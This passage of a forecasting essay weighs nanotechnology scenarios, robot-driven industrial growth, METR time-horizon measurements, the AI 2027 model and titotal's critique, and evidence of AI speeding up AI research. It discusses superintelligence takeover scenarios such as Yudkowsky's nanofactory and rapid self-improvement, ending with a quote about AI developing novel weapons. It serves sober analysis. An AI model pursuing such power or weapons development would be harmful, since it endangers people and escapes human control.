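| Nanofactory Collaboration | 2000s | Commercial nanofactories by 2030 |
| titotal | 2023 | 2083 or later, at the existing rate |

The first two forecasts have failed. The Collaboration, which planned to have many tools assembling products in parallel by 2023, is well behind its forecast.

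Parts of titotal's account are out of date too. titotal called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. Less than three years later, the Ottawa company was routinely placing such pairs, though it used silicon, which titotal had suggested would have been more useful to study than diamond.

### How many experiments would a superintelligence need?

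Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that titotal had answered the wrong question. He accepted that ordinary human research would probably not produce this technology within a lifetime, but he cared about whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He gave an 80 percent chance that a self-copying diamond nanofactory is possible in principle, and 95 percent if it could use any material. He put the chance that something of the kind will actually appear at about 50 percent, but only 5 percent for a diamond version.

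titotal thought the chance that a diamond version was possible was no more than 10 percent. With any material allowed, though, titotal was also more than 95 percent confident that some self-replicating machine could outdo bacteria. Their main disagreement was over experiments. titotal argued that an AI would either have to work through people, at human speed, or wait several years while people built it an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thought that people following an AI's instructions would work much faster than scientists do now, and that the laboratory might take less than a year. He admitted that his 50 percent was a guess and thought titotal's figures were guesses too.

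A simple formula shows why this matters so much. Suppose a project would take T₀ years at the present pace and a fraction f of that time goes on experiments. If AI makes the experiments a times faster and everything else s times faster, the project takes

T = T₀ × (f/a + (1 − f)/s).

The table uses titotal's 60 years for T₀ and assumes that AI does the thinking a thousand times faster.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments at present speed | Experiments ten times faster |
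|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 54 years | 5 years |

Making the AI think a million times faster would barely change these figures. An AI could still save time by choosing better experiments or running many at once, so the bottleneck titotal describes does not rule out rapid progress. But it means that how soon nanotechnology arrives depends on more than the AI's intelligence.

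Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that giving up diamond creates a problem, because Drexler's machines need stiff parts to put atoms in exact places. With softer materials, steps succeed only some of the time, molecules have to drift into position, and the system needs constant repair and recycling, much as a cell does. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" makes people worry about the lack of a known way to build diamond. The new term lets him choose another material, but it also makes Drexler's calculations for stiff, diamond-like parts less relevant to his scenario.

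### What AI has done for laboratory science

Protein design is the best evidence for Drexler's view. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed proteins that assembled into rings around axles, and microscope images showed the parts in several rotational positions. The parts had no motor to turn them in one direction. The next year the group used RFdiffusion, an AI program, to design proteins that would bind to five targets. About 19 percent of the designs worked, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's older methods.

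A drug company can easily afford to test 15 designs, and at a 19 percent success rate it would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that works.

Yudkowsky's scenario is far more demanding, because many new proteins have to work together without anyone testing them first. If a nanofactory needed ten new proteins and each had a 19 percent chance of working, all ten would work about once in 16 million attempts. Even at 90 percent each, all ten would work only about one time in three. A superintelligence might design proteins that work much more often, but building a machine is also far harder than binding to a target.

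The results of automated materials laboratories can be hard to check. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, in 17 days. AI helped to choose the recipes and interpret the X-ray measurements. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, it had probably made a known compound with different metals mixed at random, instead of the predicted compound with each metal in its own place. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

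Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, replied that it was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better. The robots mixed and heated materials impressively fast but were much less reliable at identifying what they had made. Identifying the product is also one of the problems Moriarty raised about mechanosynthesis. AI may help there too, and he has suggested using it to sharpen microscope tips and position atoms.

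Drexler expects design to remain the bottleneck. But titotal's argument implies that if AI produces designs faster than laboratories can make and check them, testing will become the bottleneck instead. The A-Lab's trouble identifying its own products suggests this could happen, though one project is weak evidence.

### Industrial growth with and without nanotechnology

Kurzweil relied on nanotechnology to give machine intelligence control over the physical world. In more recent scenarios, robots come before nanotechnology. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers. Nanotechnology would come last, once larger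 machines could not reproduce any faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill use Drexler's term for this final phase, "atomically precise manufacturing".

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with present physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, though they also give "a few years" in their appendix. The most recent doubling took six years. They expect much faster growth eventually because small things can reproduce quickly. Fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings, can double their numbers in days. This shows that complicated things can replicate quickly, but not that such replicators could do industrial work such as building factories.

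Their other estimate comes from experience curves, which track how costs fall as production grows. They assume that robot production increases a billionfold and doubling times fall along the way. The cautious version gives a doubling time of a few days, the middle one a few hours, and the aggressive one less than a second. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so at least the last figure is the kind of error Modis would have expected from extending a curve too far.

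Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, leaves out nanotechnology. He took American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and assumed that AI and robots could do all the work with the same production methods. Output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower starting from today's economy, and electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. Binder considers more advanced technology in his series only from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* onwards.

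Jones argues that superintelligence needs nanotechnology to affect the physical world. That is true in Kurzweil's scenario but not in Binder's, where AI acts through excavators, machine tools and robot arms. Nanotechnology would make growth faster. An economy that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubles every week does so in ten weeks. Jones's objections therefore count heavily against weekly doubling but hardly at all against yearly doubling, which depends on whether AI can run robots well enough.

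### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

In "If and Then", a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, Nordmann described a common fault in arguments of this kind. A writer supposes that a technology might be possible, then treats it as expected when describing consequences that demand attention now. Jones adds on Soft Machines that such scenarios distract from problems that new technologies already cause.

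Davidson and Hadshar write in their main text that an industrial explosion "could" enter a nanotechnology phase, but in a footnote they "expect" it to pass through every phase unless people intervene. They offer no new evidence between the two statements. For nanotechnology, they refer readers mainly to Drexler's books, which can support the first claim but not the second. They do call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its conclusions.

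*AGI Ruin* has the same fault. Yudkowsky starts from analyses of what physics should permit and concludes that a sufficiently intelligent system "will not find it difficult" to gain such power. In the later supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful at first, saying that physical possibility does not mean an early superintelligence could build the machines. A few paragraphs later, though, they present their best guess as "the most likely outcome".

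Binder avoids the fault with nanotechnology because he does not assume any. But he says in his title that AGI "will" set off an explosion, while he calculates only the fastest growth that the machinery would allow. Someone who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that his analyses show such growth is possible but tell us very little about how likely it is.

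Some conditional forecasts are useful despite Nordmann's complaint. A small chance of disaster can justify precautions, as long as the forecaster states that chance along with the conclusion. Kokotajlo did this by giving separate probabilities that a nanofactory is possible and that someone will build one, though he had little evidence for either. The opposite mistake is to assume that nobody will do something soon because nobody has done it yet, and titotal came close to making it about placing carbon atoms.

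## What the objections mean for AI timelines today

Kurzweil used the price of computing to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Most forecasters now extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems can do, so they no longer have to guess how many calculations a mind needs. They still have to choose which curve to fit to those measurements and which point on it matters, and critics have attacked both choices.

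### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, makes the measurements that forecasters use most. It pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long each task takes. It then gives the same tasks, more than a hundred of them, to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b).

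P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half, so METR calls H the model's 50 percent time horizon.

A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and varied on the rest.

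In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the longest horizon, meaning the length of software task an AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth has since sped up to about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) takes up a large share of the computing budget.

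Forecasters have often been too cautious about this measure. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had scored about five hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

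The twelve-hour figure is very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

### When will AI complete a month of work?

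METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. If a model has a horizon of H hours and the horizon doubles every T months, the best models will reach a month in

T × log₂(167/H) months.

Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026 and was one of the last models METR could measure with its older tasks. Increasing the task length from 12 hours to a month of work would take 3.8 doublings.

An S-curve needs a ceiling as well. With a ceiling of M hours, the time becomes

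T × log₂[(167/(M − 167)) / (H/(M − H))].

The table uses a ceiling of 200 hours and an early doubling time of four months. Its rows start from the low end, middle and high end of METR's interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | S-curve with a 200-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | October 2027 | December 2028 | August 2028 |
| 12 hours | May 2027 | April 2028 | March 2028 |
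| 66 hours | July 2026 | November 2026 | March 2027 |

The bottom row is probably too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the charity 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Even so, the middle row is earlier than METR's own March 2025 extrapolation, which Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) gives as late 2028 to early 2031.

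Modis's objection makes little difference unless the ceiling is low. Raising the ceiling from 200 hours to 1,000 brings the S-curve's middle date forward to June 2027, a month after the exponential's. With any ceiling below 167 hours, the horizon never reaches the 167 hours being forecast. METR declines to fit an S-curve because the horizon's growth has not yet slowed, and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to name a ceiling, but there could still be one.

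A month-long horizon would also mean less than it seems to. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The people it times know little about each project beforehand, so they work more like new recruits than experienced staff. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. The choice of tasks is a more serious problem than errors in the timings, because even a horizon that is twice too long moves the date by only one doubling time.

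### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates programming in 2027 and uses that automation to reach superintelligence within about a year. To support the date, they simulated how soon METR's horizon would grow long enough for a superhuman programmer. One version assumed that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, and this assumption had a large effect on the result.

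titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked through the code, about 300 lines of it, and objected most strongly to this curve. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together with it take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The next table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of one month of work.

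| Starting horizon | Ordinary exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |
| 15 thousandths of a second | 114 months | 42 months |

A model that can only do tasks that take a human 15 milliseconds is useless, yet the steeper curve puts it only 14 months behind one that can do tasks that take 15 minutes. The choice of curve therefore determines the forecast date almost regardless of the measurements.

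titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly. Even the version the team called exponential was not really exponential, because it added a speed-up from AI helping with research.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had read a draft and corrected some of the problems in an update that June. titotal thought most of the objections still stood. The team defended the model as the least bad one available and said that publishing it had let others find its faults. They also argued for the steeper curve on the grounds that an AI that can do everything people can do has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite, and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity.

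This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it does not establish when, or why each doubling should be 10 percent shorter. Other readers were similarly divided. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had set the chance of the steeper curve to about zero when running the code, but still thought flawed models were worth using. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal demanded too close a match with past data. The objection is partly fair, since very different curves can fit the same history, but it does not address the point about starting values.

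### How the forecasts have done

By August 2025 the steeper curve looked wrong. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks at 80 percent reliability. A reader replied that the curve required four hours by the end of the year and doubted that any model would come close. None had by then, but Naam's version of METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. The curve that titotal criticised had therefore predicted four hours on METR's tasks only a few months too early. This one match does not justify the reasoning behind the curve, because an ordinary exponential with a short doubling time would have fit about as well.

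The team has since graded its own scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, finds that events have moved at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The grading also records failed predictions. China has not merged its AI projects, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI has not risen.

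Kokotajlo's dates have moved back and forth. At the start of 2026 his median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and by spring it was mid-2028. In November he wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He deserves credit for publishing each revision, but swings of two years within one year show that the evidence does little to constrain the date.

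The August update relies less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Its authors prefer to estimate u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. If u − 1 doubles every d months and an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, the wait is

d × log₂(19/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median for d is five months.

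| Present speed-up | Basis | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR experiment | 44 months |
| 1.2 times | High end of the same experiment | 33 months |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |

This method partly meets titotal's objection, since the starting value now matters a great deal, but that value is very uncertain. METR thought its experiment gave results that were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. The staff survey's results are probably too high. The resulting dates run from September 2027 to the spring of 2030.

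### Tests and real work

For comparison with these tests, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents succeed at the work the company's researchers actually give them. From March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two groups of tasks, METR's formula converts these figures into horizons. The agents' 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. That is close to the pace on METR's own tasks, though the horizons are far shorter. The agents have become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones, so the length of task they can complete 80 percent of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

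This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only two points, and researchers may give the agents harder tasks as they improve. But Naam got the same 16 minutes from OpenAI's figures after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools, and nine minutes from Google's. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high as these values, and that the original *AI 2027* curve is more than a hundred times as high.

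Steady growth at the pace of the 50 percent horizon would close even a 33-fold gap in about two years, since that is only five doublings. Naam's finding that the 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly than forecast is a bigger problem for short timelines, because it means the gap has been widening. A company can use an agent that fails half the time if checking its work is cheap, but it still has to employ someone to check.

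Other tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. One task was to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

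### The self-improvement equation

Forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will improve AI. The simplest model of this is

dI/dt = I^k,

where I is the ability of AI systems and k describes how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by I gives a percentage growth rate of I^(k−1). If k is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If k is less than 1, the rate falls as ability rises, so growth continues but is slower than exponential. If k is greater than 1, the rate keeps rising. Starting from I = 1, the solution is then

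I(t) = [1 − (k − 1)t]^(−1/(k−1)),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(k − 1).

| k | I at t = 1 | I at t = 2 | I at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 13 | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 4 | Infinite | |

At t = 1 the rows are fairly close together, so it is hard to tell a k of 0.5 from a k of 1.2 from early data. A k above 1 means that growth accelerates until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, stops it, so nothing physical becomes infinite.

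Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubted in January 2018 that AI would improve fast enough to produce a singularity. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton's CITP, he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a comment that human population had done so for most of history, as its annual growth rate rose from about 0.001 percent to 1 percent. Christiano was right about the past, but population growth has since slowed, and he too expected any such acceleration to end eventually.

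In his next essay for Princeton CITP, Felten made a better argument, based on chess. Computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for over thirty years, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. If designing AI is similar, the rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of the AI's ability. Ability would then grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linearly.

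Felten's example measures progress in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale. A player rated D points above an opponent has odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time, and every further 120 points doubles the odds. So if a player's Elo rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. METR's results have the same ambiguity. About five points on Epoch AI's index of AI capability correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same progress is linear on the index and exponential in the time horizon. Whether Felten's example shows diminishing returns therefore depends on which scale matters for designing AI. A singularity would appear on either scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite in finite time, so does its logarithm.

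Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that supporters have not justified the growth they assume. Falling research productivity is the usual reason to doubt it, but it does not settle the value of k. In the chip industry, research effort rose 18-fold while transistor density rose about three millionfold. This fits a growth rate proportional to research effort divided by density to the power 0.2. If AI supplied research effort in proportion to its own ability, and AI research became harder at the same rate, then

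dI/dt = I × I × I^(−0.2) = I^1.8,

and growth would explode. But AI research also needs experiments, which run on chips, and smarter software does not immediately produce more chips. If the supply of computing held research effort to a fixed level, k would be only 0.8. The dispute is therefore largely over how much AI can learn from each experiment.

### What happens inside the AI companies

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up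 to AI. It reasoned that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

This surprised people who had studied the question closely. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

But outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's progress in training also sped up sharply in 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly credits automation, according to Free Press Journal's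 *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He still thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in training as soon as 2027.

A k above 1 would produce an acceleration, but a company would also see one if it adopted a very useful tool once and then levelled off at a higher speed. One year of data is not enough to distinguish the two.

Choosing experiments well, a skill researchers call research taste, matters most if computing is the bottleneck. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with verifiable results. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves in response to these results.

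METR's staff, by contrast, found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The most likely explanation is that P-Zero used tasks with verifiable results, whereas only an experienced person can judge whether a new test of AI is worth having. Much of AI research consists of tasks with verifiable results, but choosing what to work on is not one of them.

### Automating AI research

Most of the older objections have little bearing on this date. AI research doesn't require nanotechnology or a model of the brain. Institutions don't slow it much either, because the companies that build the tools are also their most eager users. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September.

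Limits on money and electricity are likely to slow the growth of computing in the early 2030s. If AI has not automated its own research by then, forecasters should expect a longer wait than today's trends imply.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that, after the November revisions, the AI Futures Project now thinks full automation of AI research is more likely than not in 2027. He puts the probability somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 60 percent chance of reaching the Automated Coder milestone, a lower bar than full automation, by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

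The project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down. Readers who drop those conditions make the mistake Nordmann described, treating a hypothetical as a fact. OpenAI's reliability figures also make 2027 look early. A date around 2030 seems more reasonable, with a real chance of 2027 or 2028.

### Doing most mental work

Software is an unusually favourable field for AI, because computers can check much of the work and AI companies know the field well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other tasks, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

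If a field's horizon is a hundredth of that in software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years if horizons double every four months and almost four years if they double every seven. Supporters of short timelines can fairly say that such gaps are small when growth is exponential. But the calculation assumes that horizons in other fields double as fast as in software, and reinforcement learning is hardest to apply where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

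Allen and Greaves's complexity brake may still apply here in a changed form. AI did not need a theory of the brain, but it may need much better ways to judge work in law, management or teaching, and those could take longer to develop than better programs. AI that had automated its own research might find them quickly, so the two dates are linked, though not necessarily the same.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. But they argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. An AI able to do most of an accountant's work will not replace many accountants until clients trust it, regulators accept it and someone takes responsibility for its mistakes.

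The argument is strong for regulated professions and weaker for work that a new company can sell directly. It also weakens as AI improves, because a system that can do a whole job requires less reorganisation than one that does only parts of it, as present systems mostly do. For these reasons, AI will probably be able to do most mental work by the early or middle 2030s, some years after it can do programming, and people will continue to do much of that work for longer.

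### Changing the physical economy

Jones's objections and those of Kapoor and his colleagues matter most for AI timelines today. Materials have to behave as designed, and someone has to get permission, build the factory and connect the power. The usual precedent for slow adoption is electricity. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not drive most of the machinery in American factories until about 1920, partly because owners had to rearrange whole buildings to benefit.

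The case for speed depends on AI supplying the engineers, managers and, through robots, the workers. Binder calculates that output could double roughly every year without new physics. American military aircraft production grew this fast during the Second World War, doubling every year on average from about 6,000 planes in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. But the factories took workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which the whole economy cannot do. *AI 2027* also forecasts help from automated factories. Lifland shortens his forecast of the step from automated programming to superintelligence partly because AI could speed up the design and production of chips.

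Even if robots and the factories they run doubled their output every year, they would take years to rival the existing economy. If they produced 1 percent of the economy's output in 2030, they would match the rest of today's economy in late 2036. If they started at 0.1 percent, it would take until 2040. With a doubling time of two years, the dates would be about 2043 and 2050. Planning disputes and slow electricity connections would especially lengthen the early doublings, when robots still depend on an economy run by people.

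AI could be used dangerously before it brings the changes Kurzweil described, such as cheap, abundant goods and much longer lives. Those changes require factories and clinical trials, while a weapon needs far less industry. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as expecting that systems produced by a self-improvement loop could "very quickly develop novel weapons".
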